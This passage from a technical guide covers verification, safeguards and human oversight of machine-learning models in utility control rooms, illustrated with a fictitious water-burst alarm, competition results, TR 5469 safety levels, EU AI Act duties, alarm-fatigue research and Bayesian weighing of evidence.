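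Giraud and colleagues also found that a network's design affects what can be proved about it. One of their designs predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional solver, which reaches its answer by repeated approximation that bounding methods cannot handle. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, and all other quantities are calculated from those voltages by algebra. Each limit then depends on only a few voltages, so the verifier can ignore most of the network's outputs when checking it. However, the predicted voltages may not match the real demand exactly, and the researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system. A provider that wants a proof should choose between these designs before training.

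An annual competition provides the best evidence on the current state of the art. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 main sets of problems. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 16 main sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

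| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Solve AC optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Classify images (residual networks) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
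| Classify images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classify images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but settled only 123 of 200 for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks. The organisers of the transformer set had also removed its easiest cases.

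The size of the input region matters at least as much. The controller certificates cover every state the controlled system can be in, but those networks have at most six inputs. The power-flow problems cover only variations around a known pattern of demand, so they give no guarantee for a grid's whole operating range. They do show the value of a thorough search, because the winner found six violations even though the designers had set the limits so that a simple search found none. The winner also proved 62 of the 69 properties, while a basic tool that used linear bounds without splitting proved 17.

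The aircraft-part networks are the most similar to the burst alarm because they also use series of sensor readings. Their properties include that errors in a few readings cannot move the estimate too far, and that the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading changes. If the burst alarm's network were of similar size, its provider could reasonably try to prove that ordinary sensor noise cannot stop the alarm from going off for a recorded burst, and that a further fall in pressure cannot turn it off.

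Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from another tool. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains hardly any counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 problems, although the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote it in two months. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a provider should run two unrelated verifiers on any property that matters.

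### Large language models

No one can yet prove useful safety properties of a large language model as a whole. One reason, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight pieces.

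Researchers can sometimes show that a model's output is stable around a single text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text inside GPT-2 and certified, for 40% of 50 samples, that the next word piece would stay the same. These certificates are not full proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, which is supported only by the absence of false certificates in the tests. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of samples, but some certificates were false. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and showing that the next word is stable does not show that the model's advice is good.

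Researchers have made more progress on checking what a language model does than on proving what it will do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that check an agent's actions against formal rules within milliseconds, but it describes scale as an unsolved problem. An operator that wants to use a language model in the control room should assume that no proof of its behaviour will be available and limit what the model can do.

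### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property that engineers specified, which may be the wrong one. Many proofs concern stability, meaning that small changes in the readings do not change the output. But if the burst alarm misses a burst, a proof of stability around those readings guarantees that it will also miss bursts that produce nearly the same readings.

The utility wants to know whether the alarm will ring for every burst. To express this as a property, engineers must first specify which readings a burst produces, usually with a hydraulic simulation. The proof then covers only bursts that fit the specification. In the sparsely metered zones, a burst may barely change any reading, and verification cannot compensate for the missing meters.

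The proof also does not show that the sensor readings are correct. If a flow meter freezes and keeps sending a normal value, the network will raise no alarm, even if the proof is correct. Engineers have to detect such faults in other ways, for example by comparing each meter with its neighbours.

If the property involves physics, the physical equations must be accurate as well. Venzke and colleagues calculated line flows for a grid with a fixed layout and constant voltage levels. Their upper bounds no longer apply if an operator switches out a line for repair, or if a load falls below 60% of its maximum, which is outside the region. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether the current readings are inside the region, and the operator needs a plan for when they are not.

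Finally, the proof must apply to the program that will run in practice. Verification methods often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one software version for checking counterexamples because rounding can change borderline results. A provider should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than it needs, verify the exact file used in the control room, and repeat the proof after every retraining.

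### Leaving the model unproved

How to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems is an open question, according to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024). An operator does not need to wait for the answer if it can make safety independent of the model.

The main guidance on this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose full text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that some international safety standards forbid AI outright. It instead classifies an AI component by its role, with levels from A to D. The examples here are from a water utility.

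| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A model that closes valves after a burst |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | The burst alarm |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model that helps to choose the limits for a conventional alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A pump scheduler that makes an emergency pump start more often |
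| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A cost forecast that never reaches the control system |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods, but no known method reduces the risk enough for Class III. Deep-learning models will usually be Class II or III. At level D, however, existing safety concepts are sufficient for every class. This is also the only level at which the report's example scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation. A designer can rarely move a neural network into a better class, but can often move it to a safer level by changing what depends on it.

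TR 5469 lists safeguards that include mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI, a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits, and redundancy using different kinds of components. The pump-scheduling model from the discussion of Article 6(1b), which fills the tank for the fire hydrants when electricity is cheapest, shows how they work. Suppose the fire service needs the water to be at least 2 metres deep.

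A short program between the model and the pumps can refuse any command that would stop the pumps when the water is low, or start a motor more than four times an hour. An engineer can verify these rules by reading them, because they hold whatever the model outputs. But they limit only the commands, so if the model leaves the pumps off for too long while the tank is still fairly full, the program may allow each decision and the water may still run low during a fire.

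**A fallback controller with a monitored switch.** The fallback is a simple controller that runs every pump at full power until the tank is full. A monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still protect the reserve. Suppose demand lowers the water by at most half a metre an hour when the pumps are off, the pumps need 30 minutes to reach full flow, the monitor checks every six minutes, and the depth gauge can be wrong by 5 centimetres. The switch must then happen at a measured depth of

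$$2.00+0.25+0.05+0.05=2.35\ \text{metres}$$

Safety now depends on a few measurable quantities and on pumps that can supply more than peak demand, rather than on thousands of learned parameters. The monitor should act on the water depth rather than the model's confidence score, because that score can be high even when the model is wrong. The model should regain control only at a level clearly above the one that triggered the monitor, say 2.8 metres, or the system may switch back and forth.

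**An independent protection system.** The fallback fails if the gauge sticks or the power goes out. A float switch that starts a separate diesel pump when the depth reaches 2 metres could provide independent protection. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes IEC 61508, under which a safety function serves "to achieve or maintain a safe state". The float switch can do this without the model's computer, gauge or power supply.

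Even then, the model can affect the risk. Suppose the float switch and its pump fail once in 100 demands. If the old controller needed them once a year, the tank would go unprotected once a century on average. If the new model keeps the water lower to save money and needs them ten times a year, the tank would go unprotected once a decade, although nobody has changed the protection system. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. An operator should therefore count these demands before and after introducing a model.

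This approach suits models that issue commands. The danger with the burst alarm is that it fails to report a burst, which limits on commands cannot prevent. The equivalent safeguard is a second alarm of a different kind, such as a fixed pressure limit in each zone. If the second alarm caught half of all bursts, and its misses were independent of the model's, the number of missed bursts would fall from 20 to about 10. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both alarms would lack data in the sparsely metered zones.

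### The legal effect of a safeguard

Separate protection can also change a model's legal status. It is one reason the European Commission's draft guidelines leave the gas-pipeline tool and the demand forecast out of the high-risk category. By the same reasoning, the pump-scheduling model would probably not be high-risk once the float switch is in place, because its failure would no longer endanger anyone.

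The argument is weaker for the burst alarm, because even with a backup its stated purpose would still be to protect people and property.

The safeguard itself can fall under the Act. A monitor that has learned from data when to take over from another model is an AI system, unlike a float switch. Because the monitor's purpose is safety, it could be high-risk even if the model it supervises is not. This is a good reason to keep the monitor simple.

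If a model remains high-risk, the safeguards still count towards compliance, since Article 15(4) names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Whether or not the model is high-risk, the operator should be able to prove that the safeguards work. It can do this by replacing the model's output with the worst commands the interface accepts, disconnecting the main gauge, and recording whether the water stays above 2 metres.

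## Letting staff check and override the model

The burst alarm protects residents only if someone in the control room acts on it, unlike a float switch, which can start a pump unattended. Article 14 requires the provider to make that response possible, and Article 26 requires the utility to assign capable people to it. How well they respond depends on how many alarms they get, how many of those are real, and what other information they can check.

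### About one alarm a day

The burst alarm rings 1,178 times in 1,000 days. A false alarm comes about once a day and a real one every five or six days. An operator who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year will handle about 86 alarms, and only 13 of them will be for real bursts.

Most alarms are false even though the model detects 90% of bursts, because there are 499 normal zone-days for every one with a burst. A 1% false-alarm rate over 99,800 normal zone-days produces 998 false alarms, while detecting 90% of 200 bursts produces only 180 real ones. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.18%.

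Published limits for alarm systems mostly concern the number of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), written for large process plants, sets a target of about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes. It rates an average above two in that time as poor and treats more than ten as a flood.

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, which the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives as the recommendation of EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. *Alarm handling* reports actual averages of 1,500 a day in petrochemical plants and 2,000 in the power industry. The fourth edition of the underlying guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), is the current reference for setting limits.

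The burst alarm takes up less than 1% of that allowance, but 85% of its alarms are false. Checking it against the IChemE limits would not reveal this weakness, though the Energy Institute lists the number of false alarms as something to monitor.

Control-room operators also have to deal with alarms other than the burst alarm. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them before the 1998 explosions, which killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. One incident produced 8,500 alarms. Filtering can help when there are so many. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated chemical plant to compare 22 people who received every alarm with 23 whose system filtered out less important ones. Most participants were engineering students. The group with filtering made significantly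 fewer errors in the scenario with an alarm flood, but not in the two simpler scenarios.

### Why operators stop responding

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, who supervised a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while doing other work. The share of real alarms varied from 10% to 90%.

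In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was real. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most participants left a significant number unanswered. In the second, participants could compare each alarm with the raw data, and they ignored far fewer. This benefit remained when the researchers made checking harder, but it depended on how much other work the participants had.

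Earlier experiments suggest that the burst alarm falls in the range of reliability where people lose trust in alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite one in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slowly when 25% were. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 students received alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. Most responded to about the same share of alarms as were real.

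At the fictitious utility, an operator with this habit, called probability matching, would respond to a random 15% of alarms and so act on only about 27 of the 180 detected bursts. If the operator cannot check alarms, it is better to respond to all of them or to none, depending on the costs. There are 5.5 false alarms for each real one, so responding to all of them is cheaper whenever ignoring a real burst costs more than 5.5 times as much as a wasted trip.

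These were laboratory tasks in which ignoring an alarm caused no real damage, so professional operators may behave more carefully. But the finding that being able to check alarms restores people's response to them is directly useful, and it held for alarms about as unreliable as this one. In another study that Manzey and colleagues cite, only 18% of alarms were real, and access to checking information helped participants tell real alarms from false ones.

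### Automation bias and the effect of explanations

Operators can also trust a model too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the error of following wrong advice from that of missing a problem the system did not flag. For the burst alarm, the second is more dangerous. There is no burst on 99.98% of the zone-days without an alarm, so operators have good reason to trust the silence, but those zone-days also include the 20 missed bursts.

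The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

It is unclear how far findings of automation bias apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online volunteers on tasks they had no stake in. All four studies without the bias tested experts on work like their own, and the studies that did find it among experts doing such work had much weaker evidence. Control-room staff may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the overall results suggest, but the survey does not show that they are immune.

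Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance on AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants judged parole cases with AI advice. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment with 1,500 people mentioned earlier, explanations made over-reliance worse.

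*Trusting the Tool* offers a plausible reason for the mixed results, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than solving the problem alone. A ranked list of sensors gives a shift operator little to check. If the explanation instead says "If this is a burst, the flow out of the tank should be about 12 litres per second above normal", the operator can check it with a glance at another meter.

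The same paper reports that people rely less on AI if they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. A burst alarm has to ring at once, but the screen can hide the model's score and explanation until the operator has looked at the curves and recorded a first judgement.

### What grid operators have tried

The best-documented case is the GridOptions tool mentioned earlier, which TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses to prevent line overloads up to 24 hours ahead. The tool presents evidence for and against several options, so operators have to compare them rather than accept or reject a single answer. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, supported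 the work.

The operators worked through 11 small tasks, and none failed, although some asked for help. Their scores averaged 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not include any case where the tool gave poor advice. The test therefore shows that experienced operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would notice its mistakes.

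In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed work in the same control room. Operators had to piece together information from many separate systems, often with little time. The AI gave advice but took no input, so an operator who rejected a plan because of information the tool lacked could not add that information. Koster proposes a single interface in which both the operator and the AI can revise a plan, guided by the French grid operator RTE's principle of giving the right person the right information at the right time.

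According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an AI tool for activating balancing energy at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, was hardly used at first, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help operate it, and between January and May 2025 turned it into an autopilot that activates the energy itself. Operators now check the results regularly instead of approving each decision. This is the company's own account and includes no figures on errors or interventions, so it is weak evidence that the new form of oversight works. But it does show that a company may automate further when staff don't have time to use a model's advice.

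Decision-making is less automated in air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) states that controllers use many support systems, but that no system in operation automates their decisions.

In its November 2025 response to a European Commission consultation, the association of European transmission operators, ENTSO-E (2025), asked for mechanisms to guarantee that AI "supports human operators rather than displacing oversight". It also wants clear liability rules for AI in control rooms, definitions of the skills operators need, and simulators they can train in.

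### Who oversees the alarm, and with what

One named person is not enough, because a shift operator sees single alarms but not trends. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three layers of oversight, which a water utility could fill like this:

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shift operator | Each alarm | Send a crew, dismiss the alarm or request another measurement |
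| Systemic | Network engineer | Months of alarms, decisions and repairs | Have sensors repaired; ask the provider to adjust or retrain the model |
| Compliance | Manager responsible for the model | Logs, training records and agreed limits | Suspend the model; inform the provider and the authority |

The fictitious utility must be able to suspend the model to comply with the Act. Under Article 26(5), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a deployer that has reason to think that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may present a risk, as the Act defines it, must stop using the system. The utility has no other burst detection, so the manager also needs a plan for monitoring the network without the model.

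A shift operator should know that only 15% of alarms are real, which zones the model covers poorly, and how to tell a burst from an open hydrant. Spending ten minutes on each alarm takes about 12 minutes a day, which the utility can easily set aside. The operator's written authority should include sending a crew at night.

For each alarm, the screen should show:

- the readings behind it, next to the usual values for that hour, and any known sensor faults
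- whether the zone is within the model's stated operating range
- how often alarms in similar zones were real (16% in well-metered zones and 14% in sparsely metered ones)
- at least one measurement that the model does not use, labelled as such
- options to send a crew or dismiss the alarm, with neither preselected

Many displays show a zone as green whenever it has no active alarm. A zone whose flow meter has failed should instead be grey, because the model cannot assess whether the zone is safe without flow readings.

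### A routine for checking an alarm

Suppose the alarm rings at 3:10 a.m. because the inflow to a zone is 12 litres per second above normal and the pressure is 0.6 bar below. The operator can work through five questions:

| Question | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input plausible? | Frozen, missing or impossible readings; recent work on the sensors | Both readings fluctuate as usual |
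| Is the case inside the model's stated range? | Working sensors, season, planned valve or hydrant work | All sensors work and nothing is planned |
| Does an independent measurement agree? | The meter at the tank outlet, which the model does not receive | Outflow is 11 litres per second above normal |
| Does the physics allow it? | Whether flow, pressure and tank level fit together | The tank is emptying faster than usual |
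| What would change my mind? | A result that would reverse the decision | Normal outflow at the tank |

The operator should answer the last question before looking at the outlet meter. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away an inconvenient reading.

Staff can do the physics check with simple arithmetic. An extra 12 litres per second is 43 cubic metres an hour. If the tank has a surface area of 400 square metres, its level should fall about 11 centimetres an hour faster than usual. After ten minutes the difference is less than 2 centimetres, which the gauge may not show clearly. The outlet meter shows the extra flow sooner, and staff can use the tank level to confirm it later.

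In this case, the operator sends a crew. If the outlet meter had shown normal flow, a faulty zone meter would have been more likely, and sending a technician might have been better. An implausible input is never enough to dismiss an alarm, because it means that nobody is monitoring the zone and someone has to measure there by other means. If the checks remain inconclusive, the operator should send a crew unless the utility has worked out that a wasted trip costs more than the risk.

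### How the routine fails

Staff have plenty of time to check one alarm a day, but bursts cluster. If eight alarms ring in an hour on a frosty night, checking each for ten minutes takes 80 minutes. Research does not settle whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation; *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites studies with each result. The utility should decide beforehand which checks to drop. In a sensible short version, staff take only the independent measurement, start with the zones where a burst would do the most damage, and call in a second person after the third alarm.

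An operator who sees 13 real bursts a year gets little practice at diagnosing them, and even less if the model makes most of the diagnoses. CIGRE, an international association of power-system experts, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI results affect operations. Amazu and colleagues describe how operators spend long periods watching automation, then suddenly have to take over when it fails. Regular drills in which operators diagnose readings from recorded bursts without the model's help maintain their diagnostic skill and show when it has faded.

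A check that uses the same sensor as the model can repeat that sensor's error. Suppose a flow meter has drifted and reads 12 litres per second too high. The model raises an alarm, the explanation attributes it to the meter's reading, the chart shows the rise, and a hydraulic calculation based on that reading finds a leak of matching size. The operator sees four signs of a burst, but all of them come from one faulty meter.

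Some connections are harder to see, such as two sensors that share a power supply or a data link, so the utility should list an independent measurement for each zone in advance. Some of the 40 sparsely metered zones may have none, and the only real check there is to send someone with a portable instrument.

### Does oversight add safety or only shift the blame?

Critics object that a human overseer mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. Even Gaube and colleagues, who favour oversight, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that formal authority does not protect a person's judgement, because the system still influences what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

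The burst alarm example makes this objection stronger than its supporters may expect. If the utility sent a crew to every alarm, it would respond to 180 of the 200 bursts and make 998 wasted trips. If operators instead checked the alarms, dismissed 900 of them, and wrongly dismissed one real alarm in ten, the error rate that HSE typically assumes, 18 of the 900 dismissed alarms would be real bursts.

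| | Crew to every alarm | Operators dismiss 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts with a prompt response | 180 | 162 |
| Wasted trips | 998 | 116 |

The checks save 882 trips but delay the response to 18 bursts. Dismissing alarms can increase the number of bursts that get a prompt response only if crews would otherwise be too busy to reach them all. **Oversight of this model adds safety mainly when people find bursts that it missed.** They would have to find 18 of the 20 missed bursts to make up for the 18 wrong dismissals. If a model issues commands instead, an operator can prevent harm directly by stopping a dangerous one.

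Despite this objection, oversight can work if the organisation measures it. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a signature under each decision does not show that oversight is effective. A utility that discovers the 18 wrong dismissals can respond, for instance by adding an independent meter or requiring a second opinion in high-risk zones. If the utility never compares dismissals with later repairs, the critics' objection applies to it. Measurement does not settle who is liable, so ENTSO-E's request for clear rules matters to the people on shift.

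### What to log, and which patterns are warning signs

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. These logs may not include what the operator did. The utility should also record:

- the operator's first judgement, the checks made and the source of each measurement
- the decision, the reason for it and the time it took
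- what the crew found, or any burst discovered later in a zone where someone had dismissed an alarm

Six months is too short for judging operators' decisions, because it covers only about 215 alarms and 33 detected bursts, shared among several operators. Two or three years would be more informative. Some bursts stay hidden for a long time after an operator dismisses the alarm, so the utility should also inspect a random sample of dismissed alarms.

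An operator who **never overrides** the model is soon easy to spot. With 85% of alarms false, an operator who has confirmed even five in a row as real bursts is probably not checking them. Sending a crew to all five is not a sign of this if the utility's policy is to send one whenever the checks are inconclusive.

**Always overriding** the model takes longer to recognise, because most dismissals are correct. If 84.7% of alarms are false, the chance that 18 in a row are all false is $0.847^{18}$, or about 5%. One operator needs about two and a half months to handle that many. A run of 18 dismissals is a reason to review the cases, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because among many operators, some will get 18 false alarms in a row by chance.

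Operators may also bypass a model altogether. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that plant operators sometimes switch off advanced control systems they do not understand or trust. Staff cannot override an alarm they have muted, so the log has to record when they mute or disable one.

The network engineer should also compare dismissals between shifts and types of zone. Staff may dismiss real alarms more often in sparsely metered zones, where they have fewer readings to check them against. If so, this adds to the disadvantage residents there already face from the model's lower detection rate. The engineer should look for causes such as missing meters or understaffed nights before blaming individuals. Operators who expect punishment for a wrong dismissal will soon send a crew to every alarm, and the log will no longer reflect their judgement.

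## Combining model outputs with expert knowledge

Utilities can apply expert knowledge before training, inside the model or after the output, but they should count each piece only once. For example, an operator who dismisses a burst alarm because a colleague has just closed a valve is using information the model lacked. The utility could instead make the valve log a model input. The model's alarms would then already account for valve operations, and an operator who discounted them again for the same reason would dismiss too many real bursts.

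### Before training

Engineers apply their knowledge when they choose the model's inputs. For example, households use little water at three in the morning, so an unusual flow at that hour is more suspicious than the same flow at breakfast. An engineer can give the model each zone's night flow minus its usual level, rather than relying on the model to learn the pattern from raw readings.

Graph neural networks can also use the pipe layout to learn how pressure changes spread, and can then estimate the pressure at junctions that have no sensors, as *The impact of sensor placement on graph-neural-network-based leakage detection* (2026) explains. Their performance depends heavily on where the sensors are.

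Experts can also supply examples that the records lack. The fictitious utility has recorded only two bursts per zone, but it can simulate thousands. According to *Factor Graph Optimization for Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), methods that combine hydraulic models with machine learning now use the hydraulic model mainly to generate training data. Any mistake in the hydraulic model then carries over into the training data. If the utility's map shows a closed valve as open, every simulated burst nearby will have the wrong pressure pattern.

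### Physical laws inside the model

During training, a computer adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how far the outputs are from the known answers. A physics-informed loss adds a penalty for breaking a physical law. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) uses such a loss for electricity grids. For a water network, it could be

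$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k^2$$

The first sum compares the model's *N* predictions $\hat y_i$ with the correct values $y_i$. In the second, $r_k$ is the water unaccounted for at junction *k*. If the model predicts that 40 litres per second enter a junction and 25 leave it through other pipes, while customers there use 10, $r_k$ is 5. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much unaccounted-for water matters compared with a prediction error.

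The penalty can mislead a burst detector, because the equation doesn't account for water escaping through a burst. If a broken pipe loses 12 litres per second, the penalty pushes the model towards flows that mask the loss. Engineers can add the escaping water to the equation as an unknown, or train the model only on days without leaks and treat a large $r_k$ in operation as a warning.

A penalty discourages violations without preventing them, and it may not reduce them much. *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks for Power Flow* (Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault, 2025) compares several ways of using the law that the power entering and leaving each point of a grid must balance. The comparison used the simplified "DC" equations and 100,000 simulated training states with at most one line disconnected. The table shows how badly the results violated the law on a 14-node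 grid.

| Method | One line disconnected | Two lines disconnected (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without physics | 40% | 47% |
| Same type of network with a physics penalty | 35% | 42% |
| Physics built into the structure | 1% | 13% |
| Physical calculation alone | 0% | 0% |

In the third method, a neural network makes a first guess at the voltage angles. The method then corrects the angle at each node over sixty rounds so that the node's power balances, given the angles at its neighbours. On a larger, 36-node grid, this method still had violations of 20%.

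The penalty also made the predictions less accurate, raising the average error on the small grid from 0.01 to 0.06. Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that physics improved most results even when added only as a penalty, but their figures support this only for physics built into the model's structure. They weighted the penalty and the data equally, and a different weighting might have worked better.

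Water researchers have also built physics into the structure. Ashraf, Artelt and Hammer (2025), in *Scalable and Robust Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems*, trained a network to do the work of the hydraulic simulator EPANET, which calculates every flow and pressure from customers' demand. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=|d^*-\hat d|+0.1\,|d^*-\tilde d|+0.1\,|\hat q-\tilde q|$$

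where each term is an average over the whole network. The neural network estimates the flows $\hat q$, which imply a demand $\hat d$ at each junction. A physical calculation then derives the pressures from these flows, and from the pressures a second set of flows $\tilde q$ and demands $\tilde d$. If the flows obey both conservation of mass and conservation of energy, the two sets agree with each other and with the true demand $d^*$. Training therefore needs no pressures or flows from the simulator.

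On the full L-Town network of 782 junctions, the average pressure error was 0.024% of the range between the lowest and highest values. The error over all quantities stayed about the same when demand varied up to three times as much as in training, and remained below 5% of the range when demand varied ten times as much. These errors were measured against the simulator, not real pipes. The method also treats each moment separately, so the researchers had to replace the water tanks, whose levels change over time, with reservoirs.

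Neither study guarantees that a learned model will always follow the law, so equipment outside the model should still enforce safety-critical limits.

### Weighing an alarm against other evidence

Once the alarm rings, the operator can combine it with other evidence using Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{burst}\mid E)}{P(\text{no burst}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{burst})}{P(\text{no burst})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{burst})}{P(E\mid\text{no burst})}$$

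The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence *E* is with a burst than without one. Bursts occur on one zone-day in 500, so the odds before any alarm are 1 to 499. The burst alarm rings for 90% of bursts and on 1% of normal zone-days, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. An alarm therefore raises the odds of a burst to 90 to 499, a probability of about 15%, which is low enough to make the alarm hard for operators to handle.

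Suppose a technician then listens to the pipe with an acoustic device, which picks up leak noise in 80% of cases with a burst and 4% of cases without one. If it picks up noise, the ratio of these rates is 20, and the odds of a burst become 1,800 to 499.

A valve operation has the opposite effect because it can change pressure and flow in the same way as a burst. Suppose the alarm rings on 20% of normal zone-days with a valve operation, instead of the usual 1%. The alarm's ratio then falls from 90 to 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5, so the alarm is 20 times weaker as evidence of a burst.

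| Evidence | Odds of a burst | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| Alarm | 90 to 499 | 15% |
| Alarm, and the device picks up leak noise | 1,800 to 499 | **78%** |
| Alarm, and the device picks up nothing | 19 to 499 | 4% |
| Alarm, and the log shows a valve operation | 4.5 to 499 | **1%** |

The last row applies only if valve operations do not cause bursts. Closing a valve quickly can send a pressure surge through old pipes, so a utility that has recorded bursts after valve operations should start from higher odds than 1 to 499.

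### Counting the same sensor twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the second source's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose that instead of sending a technician, the operator runs a hydraulic calculation that confirms 80% of bursts, as the acoustic device does. The calculation uses the same flow meter as the model, and faulty meters cause half of the model's 998 false alarms. In those 499 cases, the calculation repeats the error and confirms the alarm. In the other 499, it wrongly confirms 4%, or about 20.

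| | Acoustic reading | Calculation from the same meter |
|---|---|---|
| Real bursts confirmed, out of 180 | 144 | 144 |
| False alarms confirmed, out of 998 | 40 | 519 |
| Share of confirmed alarms that are real | 78% | **22%** |

An operator who multiplied the odds by 20 in both cases would believe that the calculation had raised the probability from 15% to 78%, when the true increase was only to 22%. Testing the calculation by itself would not reveal the problem. If every meter fault triggers the alarm, the calculation wrongly reports a burst on about 4.5% of all normal zone-days, so it looks almost as reliable as the acoustic device. The utility has to measure the ratio among cases where the alarm has already rung, which is only 0.80 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.5.

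Night-flow analysis and listening teams are the two traditional ways to find leaks, and only listening is independent of the flow meter. Some newer systems make shared dependence on the same sensor harder to notice. *AquaSentinel* (2025), for example, calculates "virtual sensors" for unmonitored parts of a network from a few real ones, so a screen might show ten sensors in agreement even though nine of the readings were calculated from the tenth.

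Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

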